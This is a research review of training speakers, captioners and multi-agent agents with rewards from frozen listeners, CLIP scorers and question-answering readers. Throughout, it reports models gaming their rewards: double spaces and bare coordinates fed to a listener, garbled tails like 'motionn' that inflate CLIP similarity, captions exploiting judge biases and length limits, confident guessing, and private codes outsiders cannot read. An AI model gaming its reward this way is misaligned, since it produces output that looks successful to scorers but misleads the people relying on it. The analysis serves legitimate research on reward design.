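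This is the clearest evidence that training against a frozen listener can help people. The speaker started from a much stronger model than those used in 2020, and it was rewarded only after completing a description. When Wright and Suhr changed the reward to credit each word that moved the listener's pointing closer to the object, the speaker began to exploit it. Success with an unrelated machine listener rose from 45.7% to 52.1%, but people did slightly worse than before training. More than half of the descriptions contained double spaces, sometimes in the middle of a word. Wright and Suhr suspect that the extra tokens gave the listener extra chances to find the object. Another speaker occasionally sent bare coordinates, which Molmo can read but people can't.

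They also tried a frozen listener that behaves more like a person. They trained it on recordings of where people look while hearing a description, so it predicts a gaze point for each word. No speaker trained with this listener developed the double spaces. One speaker matched the original model's success with people while using 4 words instead of 15, and another reached 80.0% with 9.5 words. However, the method needed tuning. With the same settings, one of the gaze rewards made a different model, LLaVA, worse than it was before training.

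Training on a few human examples worked nearly as well as any of these rewards. After Wright and Suhr trained Molmo on roughly 88 human descriptions (1% of a set of 8,800), an unrelated machine listener found 60.3% of its targets from descriptions of about three words. The best speaker trained only by reward scored 61.9% with almost 20 words. Further training with gaze rewards lowered the score of the speaker trained on human descriptions, to 55.2% in one case and 59.5% in another. Where human descriptions exist, there is a good case for using them first and checking whether the game adds anything.

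### Several partners instead of one

People who talk to many others can't easily keep a separate language for each. *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog* (Agarwal, Gurumurthy et al., 2018) applies this idea to a game in which one agent asks ten questions about a picture it can't see and a second agent answers. The questioner then estimates the features of the hidden picture, and both agents earn a reward when the estimate improves. The agents first learned from human conversations. When a single pair trained further on the game, they soon produced exchanges such as "do you recognize the guy and age is the adult?", answered by "you couldn't be late teens, his".

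Agarwal and colleagues compared that pair with one questioner and three answerers, and with three questioners and one answerer. In each batch, a randomly chosen questioner and answerer played together. People then ranked the conversations from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

| Training | Relevance of questions | Relevance of answers | Grammar of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human conversations only | 1.97 | 2.09 | 2.20 |
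| One questioner, one answerer | 3.57 | 3.77 | 3.75 |
| One questioner, three answerers | 2.20 | 2.28 | 2.05 |
| Three questioners, one answerer | 2.24 | 1.84 | 1.98 |

The single pair came last on every measure, and the groups did about as well as agents that had never played. The groups also kept the benefit of playing, since their picture estimates held up over the ten rounds while those of the agents trained only on human conversations got worse.

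Less training could explain part of this. All versions trained for the same length of time, so each of three answerers played only a third of the batches and had less opportunity to drift. But a single answerer with three questioners got as much practice as the answerer in the single pair, and people ranked its answers far higher. The variety of partners probably matters, though Agarwal and colleagues can't say how much.

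Training in a fixed group doesn't guarantee that agents keep using English, because the whole group can drift together. Gupta and colleagues argue that the members start out different but, with enough training, adapt to one another until they all share the same private habits, and that the group then offers no more variety than a single partner. Their method therefore keeps adding newly trained agents to the group. Differences in performance between the speakers grew during training instead of shrinking.

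One test for private habits paired speakers and listeners from five separate training runs. Success barely depended on whether partners came from the same run when agents were trained with the growing group. Agents trained with an earlier method that uses a fixed group did clearly better with partners from their own run. In games with people, the growing group also came closest to the success of two humans playing together. Variety discourages private habits, but it doesn't supply the English meanings of words. Separate runs presumably agreed on those meanings because all the agents in these comparisons had also learned from human captions.

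### When people can learn the convention

Testing with people is the most reliable check, and it has revealed problems that tests with machine partners did not. In *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (2017), people questioned an agent about a hidden picture and then tried to identify it. One version of the agent was known to work better than another with a machine questioner, but people did no better with it. None of the experiments discussed here trained agents with human partners, presumably because training would require far too many games.

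When people judge an agent's language, the results depend heavily on whether they can learn its habits. Gupta and colleagues never gave a person two games in a row with the same agent, so that players could not learn, for example, that a particular speaker says "onion" for cats. In ordinary conversation, people learn such habits all the time. If you tell a visitor to meet you "on the eighth floor patio of the computer science building", the next time you can just say "on the patio".

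In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained models to form such conventions. Their speaker, based on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, repeatedly describes the same four pictures, with the earlier rounds in its context. During training it writes four candidate messages for each target, and a simulated listener guesses the target from each one. The shortest message that works becomes the preferred example, and every candidate that is longer or fails becomes a rejected one. If "two kites over a sandy beach" and "kites, beach" both work but "kites" doesn't, the speaker learns to prefer "kites, beach". Later in the game, when the listener has already seen that phrase, "beach" alone might be enough.

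When people played with this speaker over photographs, its messages shrank by 41% during the game, while success rose by about 16%. By the fourth repetition of a picture, people also responded 52% faster. With tangrams, abstract shapes that have no standard names, messages shrank by 29% and success rose by 27%. Training required rewards for both success and brevity. A speaker rewarded only for success was more accurate, but its messages grew 7% longer during the game. With a speaker rewarded only for brevity, a simulated listener performed close to chance.

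A convention like "beach" means more to the two players than it would to a stranger, much as "Mike has a hat" did. But "Mike has a hat" acquired its meaning over many training rounds that no person saw. In the experiment by Vaduguru and colleagues, the person was present from the first full description, saw the right answer after every guess, and could follow each step as the message got shorter. The simulated listener also helped, because it had learned from ordinary captions and gave the speaker little reason to invent anything stranger than an abbreviation. It would have been useful to test a new person brought in halfway through the game. A newcomer would probably struggle with human players as well, because pairs of people also settle on short names that differ from those of other pairs.

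Current models can depart from ordinary English without being trained to. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to invent a concise language for a set of ten pictures and then use it. When the pictures were flags and the descriptions were about ten characters long, the listener picked the right flag 89% of the time with the invented language, compared with 79% for natural language of the same length. The invented language also did better on photographs, but not on computer-generated scenes of simple solid shapes. Under the tightest length limits, most of its words were new.

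These codes were more efficient only for listeners who knew about them. A copy of the model that read the messages as ordinary language scored 10 to 15 points lower on flags and 30 to 40 points lower on the scenes of solid shapes. More generally, Carmeli and colleagues found that models can produce messages that outsiders struggle to interpret. A grounding loss offers no direct protection against this, because it acts during training and these models were only following an instruction.

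## Captioners rewarded for captions that identify their picture

In the translation game, the retrieval reward was an extra term from an unreliable scorer, and on its own it recovered only about 2 of the 15 BLEU points that the speaker had lost. In captioning research, all or most of the captioner's reward has come from a frozen scorer that compares its sentence with the picture. There is no listener to adapt to the captioner's habits, so the usual kind of private code can't form, but the captioner can still learn whatever wording the scorer overrates.

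In *Show, Tell and Discriminate*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) built an early version that rewarded a caption for matching its own picture better than it matched the others in the batch. Methods from that period also rewarded overlap with human captions. In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022) note that the two rewards needed careful balancing. They set out to remove human captions from the reward.

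### CLIP similarity as the whole reward

Their captioner first imitated the human captions in MSCOCO for 15 passes through the training data, then trained for another 25 on this reward:

R(I, c) = 2.5 × max(0, cos(I, c))

Here cos(I, c) is the cosine between CLIP's vectors for the picture I and the caption c. There are no distractors, so the reward depends only on the caption's similarity to the target, and a caption isn't penalized for suiting other pictures just as well.

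The training method is REINFORCE with a self-critical baseline. For each picture, the captioner writes two captions. One comes from greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word at every step. The other, ĉ, comes from beam search, which follows several candidate sentences at once and usually finds a more probable one. The parameters then move in the direction

[R(I, ĉ) − R(I, ĉ_greedy)] ∇ log P(ĉ|I)

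Suppose the greedy caption is "a dog on a beach", with a reward of 0.74, and beam search finds "a wet dog on a beach", with a reward of 0.79. Training makes the words of the second caption more likely, with a weight of 0.05, the difference between the two rewards. A running average of past rewards would be a cruder baseline than the greedy caption's reward, because some pictures get a high similarity with almost any caption. Subtracting the rewards of two captions for the same picture cancels this effect.

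The table compares the rewards. CIDEr is multiplied by 100, so the 0.59 that Havrylov and Titov reported would be 59. The last column is the share of captions for which a CLIP model ranked the right picture first among the test pictures.

| Reward after imitation | BLEU | CIDEr | CLIP similarity | Right picture first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 110.3 | 0.758 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr | 38.2 | 124.9 | 0.759 | 20.9% |
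| CIDEr and CLIP | 37.7 | 124.6 | 0.772 | 24.4% |
| CLIP | 6.2 | 11.2 | 0.860 | 42.5% |
| CLIP and grammar | 16.9 | 71.0 | 0.793 | 35.8% |
| Human captions | – | – | – | 29.5% |

When CLIP was the only reward, the captioner's retrieval score nearly doubled and exceeded that of human captions, but its English became garbled. One caption for an airport began sensibly with "several rows of planes parked outside a terminal window area" and ended in "motion position area motionn". A caption for cyclists in a street ended in "motion stance p".

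The damage is mostly structural drift. Cho and colleagues asked five people to write phrases about the background, the objects and the relations between objects in each of 1,000 pictures, then checked how many of those words the captions contained. After training with the CLIP reward, captions contained 20.8% of the background words and 26.4% of the object words, compared with 11.6% and 13.0% after imitation alone. The captioner was therefore naming more of what people saw, but the measure ignores wrong words, so it does not penalize "motionn" or invented objects.

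"Motion" turned up at the end of both captions, although one of the pictures shows parked planes. It may be a word that raises CLIP's similarity with pictures in general. A pure similarity reward has no defence against such a word, but a retrieval reward with distractors does. If adding "motion" raises the similarity with every picture by the same amount k, then

log [ exp(s_t + k) / Σ_x exp(s_x + k) ] = log [ exp(s_t) / Σ_x exp(s_x) ]

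where s_t is the similarity with the target and the sum runs over all the candidates. The extra k cancels, so the word earns nothing. Two captions are thin evidence for this explanation, though later measurements by another team fit it.

### Adding a score for grammar

CLIP's training, like that of the scorer in the translation game, put little pressure on it to learn grammar, so Cho and colleagues added grammar training. They damaged human captions by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words, and trained a small network on top of CLIP's text encoder to estimate g(c), the probability that a caption is grammatical. At the same time, they kept training the text encoder to match captions with pictures, but left the image encoder fixed. The new reward was 2R(I, c) + g(c).

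With the grammar score added, CIDEr rose from 11.2 to 71.0, and retrieval fell from 42.5% to 35.8%, still above human captions. The grammar score may not explain all of the improvement, because the text encoder also changed as it learned from well-formed captions. This training also brought human captions back into the process, since the scorer has now learned from them, even though the reward doesn't compare new captions with human ones.

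Cho and colleagues had ten people judge each pair of captions on each criterion, using 50 pictures. People preferred the grammar version to the captioner trained on CIDEr by 51% to 31%, but preferred it to plain imitation by only 49% to 42%. Against imitation, it won clearly on attributes such as colour (57% to 37%) and tied on relations between objects (44.6% to 44.2%). The paper overstates these results as a strong preference on every criterion. With only 50 pictures, the overall lead over imitation could be due to chance.

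The CLIP-only captioner, which had the best retrieval score under CLIP, wasn't in that comparison. *Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization* (Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues, 2024) reports a later study in which people compared both it and the grammar version with the paper's own captioner. People judged the CLIP-only caption more helpful to someone who can't see the picture 11% of the time, and more correct 18% of the time. For the grammar version, the figures were 41% and 37%.

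### Testing with a relative of the scorer

Machine captions identified pictures better than human captions when a CLIP model did the retrieval, but the result could differ with a person or another model. CLIP also supplied the reward, so wording that exploits CLIP's mistakes can raise both the reward and the retrieval score. Testing with a different version of CLIP would help only a little, since the versions tend to share training data and therefore mistakes.

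The result also has innocent explanations. MSCOCO annotators wrote without distractors in mind and often mentioned only the main objects, and the test used only one of the five human captions for each picture. The higher scores on background and object words suggest that the captioner did add detail. But CLIP's 42.5% score doesn't show how much of the gain comes from detail and how much from phrases like "motion position area", and measuring that requires a test in which people use the captions to find the picture.

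### Helping a frozen retriever

Dessì and colleagues ran such a test. Their captioner, ClipCap, passes features from a frozen CLIP image encoder through a small network into GPT-2. One version had learned from MSCOCO and another from Conceptual Captions, a set of about 3 million web pictures with their alt text. The researchers then trained both further on pictures alone, using the softmax retrieval reward with 99 random distractors.

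After training with this reward, CLIP's accuracy at picking the target from 100 pictures rose from 74.2% to 84.8% on MSCOCO and from 82.5% to 94.4% on Conceptual Captions. With human captions, it was 76.3% and 81.6%. The same CLIP model gave the reward, so these figures have the weakness just described. CIDEr, which compares the captions with human wording, is more informative here.

| Captioner learned from | Tested on | Before | After |
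|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO | MSCOCO | 108.6 | 105.4 |
| MSCOCO | Flickr | 41.7 | 44.8 |
| MSCOCO | Pictures of unfamiliar objects | 51.7 | 57.1 |
| Conceptual Captions | Conceptual Captions | 87.2 | 55.3 |
| Conceptual Captions | MSCOCO | 37.0 | 53.2 |
| Conceptual Captions | Flickr | 27.6 | 36.4 |

Each captioner moved away from the wording it had learned and towards the wording people used elsewhere. The fall from 87.2 to 55.3 occurred mostly because the captioner imitated alternative text less, and such text is often useless without its web page. Taken alone, the fall would look like severe drift. For one picture, the original captioner reproduced the human text exactly, "digital art selected for the #", while the retrained one wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars".

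The vocabulary changed in the same direction. The adjectives most typical of the human captions included "new", "other" and "musical". The retrained captioner's most typical adjectives were "red", "green", "blue" and "black". Abstract nouns such as "time" and "style" gave way to "forest", "dress" and "lake".

In the human test, people tried to pick the target from ten similar-looking pictures from Conceptual Captions. They succeeded 36.2% of the time with the original captioner's captions, 42.8% with the human text and 47.6% with the retrained captioner's captions. Each kind of caption was tested on 500 sets of pictures. If each set got one answer, the improvement over the original captioner is unlikely to be due to chance, but the lead over the human text could be. Beating the human text is also a weak test, since it wasn't written to help a reader pick out a picture. Still, the experiment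 shows that a retrieval reward from a frozen scorer can make captions more useful to people.

A caption can help people identify a picture even if part of it is false. The retrained captioner wrongly called one cartoon avatar a bird, but it also mentioned the avatar's pink nose, and that was enough for people to find it.

### What kept the captions readable

Dessì and colleagues used no grammar score, language-model reward or KL penalty, yet they report no repetition or broken grammar. They attribute this to starting with a captioner that already wrote fluent English. That can't be the full explanation, because the captioner of Cho and colleagues also wrote reasonable English before training with the CLIP reward degraded it.

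Other differences probably matter too, though nobody has varied them one at a time. GPT-2 had seen far more text than a captioner trained only on MSCOCO. The learning rate was only 10⁻⁷, so the captioner changed little. Captions ended at the first full stop or after 40 tokens, which leaves less room for a tail like "motion position area motionn". The distractors also cancel the benefit of words that raise a caption's similarity to every image. Dessì and colleagues tried a plain similarity reward and retrieval was slightly worse, at 85.2% instead of 86.2%, but they give no fluency figures for it.

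The appendix to Dessì and colleagues' paper suggests that more pressure to identify the picture would have caused problems. When ten of the random distractors were replaced with pictures similar to the target, retrieval on MSCOCO improved by 0.4 points and CIDEr fell from 105.4 to 98.7. On Conceptual Captions, which the captioner had never seen, both measures got worse. The harder distractors may have led to more precise words, as one would expect, but Dessì and colleagues suspect that the captioner was also fitting quirks of the retriever.

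Results on a set of near-identical video frames hint at something similar. Choosing among ten frames, CLIP found the right one 22.3% of the time with human captions and 36.2% with captions from ClipCap retrained on Conceptual Captions. The machine captions were probably not that much more precise. ClipCap uses a CLIP encoder, so its captions may mention the features that CLIP registers most strongly. BLIP, a captioner with a different encoder, improved by only 0.7 points on the same frames after retraining. But it improved by almost 6 points on ordinary Flickr pictures, so the method can work without a shared encoder.

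### Staying close to the original captioner

Moratelli and colleagues made the restraint explicit. They first repeated the experiment with CLIP similarity as the only reward and got an even worse result. With their largest image encoder, the final CIDEr score was 1.1, and only 2.6% of captions passed an automatic grammar check.

They then started from the same conditional prior that Lazaridou and colleagues used in 2020, a KL penalty, here with weight β, for moving away from the original captioner. The best possible solution has a simple form:

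P(c|I) ∝ P₀(c|I) exp(R(I, c)/β)

where P₀ is the original captioner. A higher reward multiplies a caption's original probability by a limited factor. In the experiment by Cho and colleagues, the CLIP-only captions had an average similarity of 0.860 and the grammar version 0.793, a gap of 0.067. With β at 0.2, the value that Moratelli and colleagues chose, that gap multiplies the odds by exp(0.067/0.2), or about 1.4. A garbled caption with that advantage would overtake a fluent one only if the original captioner already considered it about 72% as likely. It would normally be many orders of magnitude less likely.

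Their actual method, DiCO, uses the similarity indirectly. The captioner writes five candidates for a picture, and the scorer picks the best. Training raises the probability of that caption relative to the original captioner and lowers that of the other four, with more weight on those the scorer rated further behind. With CLIP as the scorer, DiCO reached a CIDEr of 82.6, and 95.4% of its captions passed the grammar check.

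The collapsed captioner had the higher CLIP similarity, 0.865 against 0.837, but its captions retrieved the right picture less often, 43.3% against 46.5%. This fits the idea that some wording raises similarity with every picture. Beyond a certain point, extra reward did not improve identification, even when the search used CLIP.

Unlike the method that collapsed, DiCO uses a KL term to stay close to the original captioner and learns from comparisons among five probable captions instead of from a raw score, so it rarely has any gibberish to reward. The results show that this combination works, but not that the KL term alone prevented the collapse. Another option is to improve the scorer. In *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024) trained theirs to reject captions produced by a frozen captioner, which reduced the repetition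 and bad grammar that CLIP lets through.

Keeping captions faithful is harder than keeping them fluent. Gaur, Singh and Tapaswi (2024), in *No Detail Left Behind*, found that training on a retrieval reward tends to make captions less faithful and can lead captioners to describe things that aren't there. We would expect this from a scorer that works by association. If CLIP links surfboards with beaches, then adding a surfboard to the caption helps distinguish a beach from a car park, even when the beach is empty. This is the same shortcut as using "dolphin" for the sea, but here a reader can't tell that the surfboard is only a clue. Gaur and colleagues propose starting with a better captioner and gradually making the retrieval task harder.

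### Captions that have to answer questions

*CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a newer reward based on question answering instead of retrieval. A language model that can't see the picture reads the caption and answers multiple-choice questions about the picture. The captioner's reward is the share of questions the model answers correctly. For example, if a question is about the colour of a frisbee and the caption mentions a "red frisbee", the model can answer "red".

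The captioner is the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, and the reader is a frozen, text-only Qwen2.5 of the same size. A KL penalty keeps the captioner close to its starting point. A larger vision model wrote questions for about 75,000 pictures, and a filter kept only the questions that a small vision model answered correctly with the picture and incorrectly without it. The reader has no visual knowledge, so only the answer key links the captions to the picture. Because the reader knows ordinary English, a captioner that swapped "red" and "blue" would fail every question about those colours.

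Training with one question per picture raised the average score on five benchmarks from 40.6 to 48.0, and training with three raised it only slightly more, to 48.5. The captioner doesn't see the question in advance, so it has to describe everything that might come up.

Xing and colleagues also tried having a vision-language model grade the captions, but the captioner learned to exploit the biases of both judges they tested. One judge favoured short captions, and the captions shrank to just ":description". The other favoured long ones, and the captioner wrote long passages unrelated to the picture. Grading by exact answers to fixed questions leaves less room for such preferences.

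The main test of caption quality, much like the reward, has a text-only model answer benchmark questions from the caption. The average score rose from 39.9 to 48.3, matching a 72-billion-parameter captioner from the same family. But the model that read the captions in this test was a fine-tuned version of the one used in training, so the test is partly circular, though less so than the CLIP experiments. A separate test used the captions to train other vision-language models. With the same pictures and only the captions changed, the average score on 12 benchmarks rose from 57.1 to 59.9. This is better evidence, because a new model gains little from captions tuned to another model's quirks. None of the tests had people use the captions.

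Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *CapRL++*, extended the method to video and found that the captioner could game it. Longer captions make more questions answerable, so the captioner wrote longer ones until over 30% reached the length limit. *CapRL++* therefore adds a reward for brevity, which stays at full value up to 2,048 tokens and falls to zero at 3,072, even though the paper describes correct answers as a hard-to-hack target.

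The reward also favours guessing. Suppose the reader must answer a question about the colour of a frisbee, with four options, and the captioner is 40% sure that it is red. If the caption leaves out the colour, the reader guesses and is right 25% of the time, compared with 40% if the caption says the frisbee is red. The reward penalises a false statement no more than an omission, so the captioner does best to state any guess that beats chance.

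The published results seem to largely fit this prediction. On a picture benchmark, coverage of detail rose from 59.3 to 73.7, while factuality rose only slightly, from 79.3 to 80.5. The 72-billion-parameter model covered less (69.7) but was more factual (83.8). On three video tests, captions included far more of the reference details than before, but the share of their statements that matched the reference fell from 80–89% to 71–82%.

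Yang and colleagues attribute the fall to the captions' greater length, which adds some errors but also true details that the references omit. The point about omitted details is fair, but on one of the three tests the figure still fell by 7 points even though they had added denser references and told the judge to accept plausible details that the original references lacked. Deducting marks for the reader's wrong answers, but not for "not stated", would remove the incentive to guess.

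### A model that reads its own description

*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model both to write descriptions and to test them. Given a picture and a question, the model writes a description, some reasoning and an answer. It then answers the question again, with the description in place of the picture. The description earns a reward if the second answer is correct.

This arrangement is meant to stop the model from guessing the answer from the question alone, but it also recreates the jointly trained listener. The model stays fixed while it writes and reads, and each round of training then changes it in both roles at once. The method includes a KL penalty. In the general formula at the start of the paper, the penalty is for distance from the frozen pretrained model. In the final loss, as printed, it is for distance from the model's probabilities in the latest round of sampling,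 which slows the model's change but doesn't limit how far it can move over many rounds.

One measurement by Li and colleagues would probably reveal a private code, although they designed it for another purpose. They give the description and the question to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which took no part in the training, and count how often the trained model is right and Gemini is not. A private code would raise this count, as it raised the trained listener's lead over people in the 2020 experiments.

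With 3 billion parameters, the reported rate was 9.4% with the description reward and 10.4% without it. With 7 billion, it was 9.8% and 10.1%. The second difference is doubtful, because a plain average of the seven published benchmark scores gives 8.7% for both, and the rate was worse with the reward on three of the seven. There is therefore no sign of a private code after 200 training steps, and little sign that the reward made descriptions more complete. Answers improved, with the 7-billion-parameter model averaging 52.2%, up from 50.7% when trained on the final answer alone.

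### Redrawing the picture

Cycle consistency requires that a picture turned into words and back look roughly like the original. *Visual Fact Checker* (2024) uses it to evaluate captions. A text-to-image model generates a new picture from the caption, and CLIP measures how similar the two pictures are.

A training reward could compare the original picture with one that a frozen image generator draws from the caption. This would expose a swap of "red" and "blue", provided that the comparison registers colour. If CLIP makes the comparison, the reward will have CLIP's blind spots. The generator also fills in whatever the caption leaves out, so a caption that only says "a kitchen" may get credit for a stove and a sink. It will also draw from a list of keywords, so the reward does little to keep captions grammatical.

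Research on image generators, which do the reverse of captioning, suggests what to expect from captioners. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines generators that learn from automatic scorers and finds that, in every setting, they produce unrealistic artifacts that still score highly. Adding a scorer trained on about 200 pictures, some with such artifacts and some without, reduced the problem.

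*A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) trains a captioner without a reader. Its objective pushes the captioner's internal representation of a picture towards a frozen embedding of that picture, so that the network retains fine details. Because no scorer grades the finished caption, the captioner can't gain from odd wording, but the loss also doesn't check that the words are true.

### Why a fixed scorer stops helping

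All of these scorers are right about most ordinary captions and wrong about some. We can write the score of a caption as

s(c) = q(c) + e(c)

where q is how well the caption really fits the picture and e is the scorer's error. Training searches for captions with a high s, and it finds them by raising either part. If q and e vary independently among the captions within reach, with normal distributions and standard deviations σ_q and σ_e, then the share of any gain in score that is real is, on average,

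σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

Early in training, captions differ a lot in quality, and their wording is close to what the scorer was trained on, so its errors are small. With σ_q = 3 and σ_e = 1, 90% of the gain in score is real. Later, the captioner already mentions most of what matters, so captions differ less in quality, while stranger wording makes the scorer's errors larger. With σ_q = 1 and σ_e = 3, only 10% of the gain is real, although the score rises just as before. If the wording that produces large errors is also bad wording, quality falls while the score rises, as happened with the captions that ended in "motionn".

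A more detailed scorer isn't necessarily harder to game. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained vision-language models to answer or refuse questions about pictures, and had a much larger model judge how often the outputs gamed the reward. With a reward that compared answers with a reference, the rate was 25.5% for a model with 2 billion parameters. Adding a keyword check for visual evidence raised the rate to 27.7%. On ambiguous questions, it rose from 30.6% to 36.7%. The model could earn the extra reward by naming objects without checking the picture for them.

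Yao and colleagues report that a vision-language model checked evidence better than keywords did and reduced gaming. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because they tested the keyword check on the safety questions and the model-based check on questions about charts. They also used the same model as an evidence checker during training and as an evaluator. Larger models gamed the rewards less. When the reward ignored whether the answer was correct, the gaming rate fell from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters to 18.3% at 32 billion, but more than half of the larger model's outputs were still worse than before reinforcement learning.

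A finer-grained penalty may be harder to exploit. In *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026), a judge marks the words that describe something absent from the picture, and training discourages only those words. The rate of such errors fell at first and then levelled off. The paper takes this as evidence against gaming, because a model learning to fool the judge would have kept lowering the rate. But the rate would also level off if the model had learned to fool the judge on only some kinds of error. If the rate comes from the same judge, as the argument implies, distinguishing these two cases would require a different judge.

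Dessì and colleagues suggest switching between several retrievers during training, so that a caption has to work for all of them. This resembles the averaging over 30 listeners that reduced nonsense in the coloured-shapes game. It should remove errors specific to one retriever but not errors they share, so the retrievers would ideally have learned from different data. It would also be sensible to test the captions on a retriever, or preferably a group of people, not used in training, and to stop training when their results begin to fall, even if the reward is still rising.

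## Agents that describe their own observations in multi-agent tasks

CLIP can judge captions because it was trained on captioned pictures from the web. Nobody has captioned what a simulated robot sees while it searches a maze, so agents that move around and act together need another anchor for word meaning. One option is a reconstruction loss, which ties an agent's messages to its own observations.

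### Broadcasting a compressed view

In 2021, Lin and colleagues trained agents that describe their own observations to each other but share no parameters or gradients. At each step, an agent's image encoder turns its view into 128 numbers. A second network compresses these into ten binary digits, enough for 1,024 different messages, and a decoder is trained to recover the 128 numbers from the digits. The agent broadcasts the digits, and on the next step every agent combines the messages with its own view to choose an action.

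The network that writes the messages learns only from the decoder's error, and no gradient passes between agents. The task reward can still affect the messages indirectly, because it trains the image encoder that the speaking and acting parts share. This is probably useful. The decoder has to match the encoder's output, which would be trivial if that output were the same for every view. The reward discourages this shortcut, because an agent can't choose good actions from such features.

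There are three tasks. In the first, two agents each see a photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten kinds of object, and must name the object in the other's picture. In the second, two agents must open a red door and then a blue one, and get nothing if they open the blue one first. In the third, three agents look for a goal in a 15-by-15 grid, and each sees only the 7-by-7 area around it. The results in the table are averages over ten training runs.

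| Messages | Photographs (reward) | Doors (reward) | Goal (steps, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.082 | 0.123 | 169.0 |
| Trained by reward | 0.099 | 0.174 | 184.8 |
| Trained by reward, with extra incentives to signal and listen | 0.142 | 0.729 | 158.0 |
| Full internal state of the policy network | 0.346 | 0.912 | 111.1 |
| Autoencoder | 0.348 | 0.984 | 103.5 |

Agents that learned their messages from reward alone did little better than agents with no messages. Agents that sent the autoencoder's ten digits did at least as well as agents that broadcast the policy network's entire last hidden layer.

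The agents still misnamed most of the photographs, though. A reward of 0.348 means that they named about 35% correctly, compared with 10% by chance. Four binary digits are enough to name ten kinds of object, so bandwidth wasn't the obstacle. The autoencoder may have encoded background such as sky and grass instead of the object. But agents that broadcast their full internal state did no better, so perhaps the image encoders never learned to recognise the objects well.

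Lin and colleagues also trained the messages on the reward, using an extra policy on top of the autoencoder. Scores fell in the photograph and door tasks and stayed about the same in the goal-search task. Training for up to a million iterations didn't help, and neither did alternating between the reward and reconstruction objectives.

### Understanding without agreement

This training doesn't make two agents use the same code. One agent might send 0110100111 when it sees an open red door, while its partner sends 1100001010 for the same view. Each listener receives the messages in a fixed order, so it can learn each teammate's code separately. It only has to discover that opening the blue door after 0110100111 brings a reward.

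Learning to communicate from reward alone is harder because early messages are close to noise. The listener learns to ignore them, so the speaker gains nothing by improving them. With an autoencoder, the messages carry information about the speaker's observations before the listener learns to use them. But the listener learns to interpret messages only from the teammates it trained with.

Lo, Foerster and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning*, made the codes match. Their agents send continuous vectors, and the loss for a message m is

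−average over h of log [ exp(m·h/η) / Σ_k exp(m·k/η) ]

Here h runs over the other messages that agents sent at about the same time in the same episode, k runs over all the other messages in the batch, and η is a constant. The loss pulls together messages about the same situation and pushes apart messages from different episodes. Agents trained this way sent more similar messages when they received the same observation. They also beat autoencoder agents on three tasks, although their lead was small in a traffic task that needs little communication.

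Agents trained with this loss can share a code that differs from English. The loss depends only on dot products such as m·h, which stay the same if every agent rotates its vectors in the same way, so a whole team could swap the meanings of "red" and "blue" without increasing the loss.

Du, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, provide the most direct evidence that being tied to the world and being tied to human language are separate properties of messages. In their task, three predators had to find a prey on a small grid. They combined an autoencoder, a contrastive loss, and an alignment loss that pulls messages towards English sentences GPT-4 wrote in similar situations, then removed one component at a time.

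| Version | Steps to finish | Similarity to GPT-4's sentences | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three components | 9.13 | 0.87 | 65 |
| No English alignment | 10.87 | 0.06 | 4 |
| No autoencoder | 11.02 | 0.84 | 56 |
| No contrastive loss | 11.26 | 0.82 | 53 |

Without the alignment loss, the messages had no measurable resemblance to English, but the agents needed fewer than two extra steps. The paper labels this result as coming from the version in which predators can see neighbouring squares, but the scores match its results for blind predators, which took almost 20 steps without messages. The unaligned code was therefore very useful to the team.

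The language scores are near zero partly because of how they are measured. Du and colleagues compare messages with English through a small network that maps symbols to sentence vectors, and without the alignment loss, nothing trains that network towards English. Someone who collected enough examples could probably still work out what the messages mean.

### Teaching agents a small human language

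In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues wrote a set of rules, which they call an oracle, that turns any observation into a short description, such as "Prey North East". The descriptions use a vocabulary of 6 to 11 words, depending on the task.

Two supervised losses teach this language while the agents learn the task. A captioning loss trains each agent to reproduce the oracle's description of what it sees. A contrastive loss, modelled on CLIP's, trains a text encoder and an observation encoder to give similar vectors to an observation and its description, and dissimilar vectors to mismatched pairs. The method divides each loss by its value in the previous training iteration so that no single loss dominates. The supervision continues throughout training, which Lowe and colleagues had found important in their picture game.

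The five tasks were two hunts for prey, a hunt for gems that take up to three agents to collect, a task in which two agents must find landmarks of the same colour, and one in which each agent knows only its partner's destination. In all five, the language-trained agents finished ahead of agents with an autoencoder, agents with an unrestricted learned code, and agents that imitated sentence vectors. The language-trained agents learned fastest in three of the tasks, and their messages averaged only 1.19 words.

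The comparison with the autoencoder is a bit unfair, because its messages consisted of two numbers, while an observation in the grid hunts includes the colours of 25 squares, or 75 numbers. A longer message might have narrowed the gap.

The oracle also mentions only what matters for the task, an advantage that has nothing to do with English. An autoencoder has to preserve the empty squares as well as the prey. These agents begin with no knowledge of any language, so replacing "north" with an invented word throughout training should give the same scores. The team benefits from a short, consistent code for the right things, and using English words for it matters only when someone who already knows English joins in.

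In ablations of a hunting task on an 18-by-18 grid, agents that learned the language but couldn't send messages did better than silent agents that never learned it, so part of the benefit of learning the language doesn't come from communication. Among agents that received the oracle's perfect descriptions, those that had also learned to produce such descriptions did better. Learning to describe the world in terms of prey and directions evidently improved what the agents extracted from their own observations. Agents that wrote their own messages did about as well as those that used the oracle's. Agents that sent raw observations did worse than any version that communicated in the language, even though the raw observations left nothing out.

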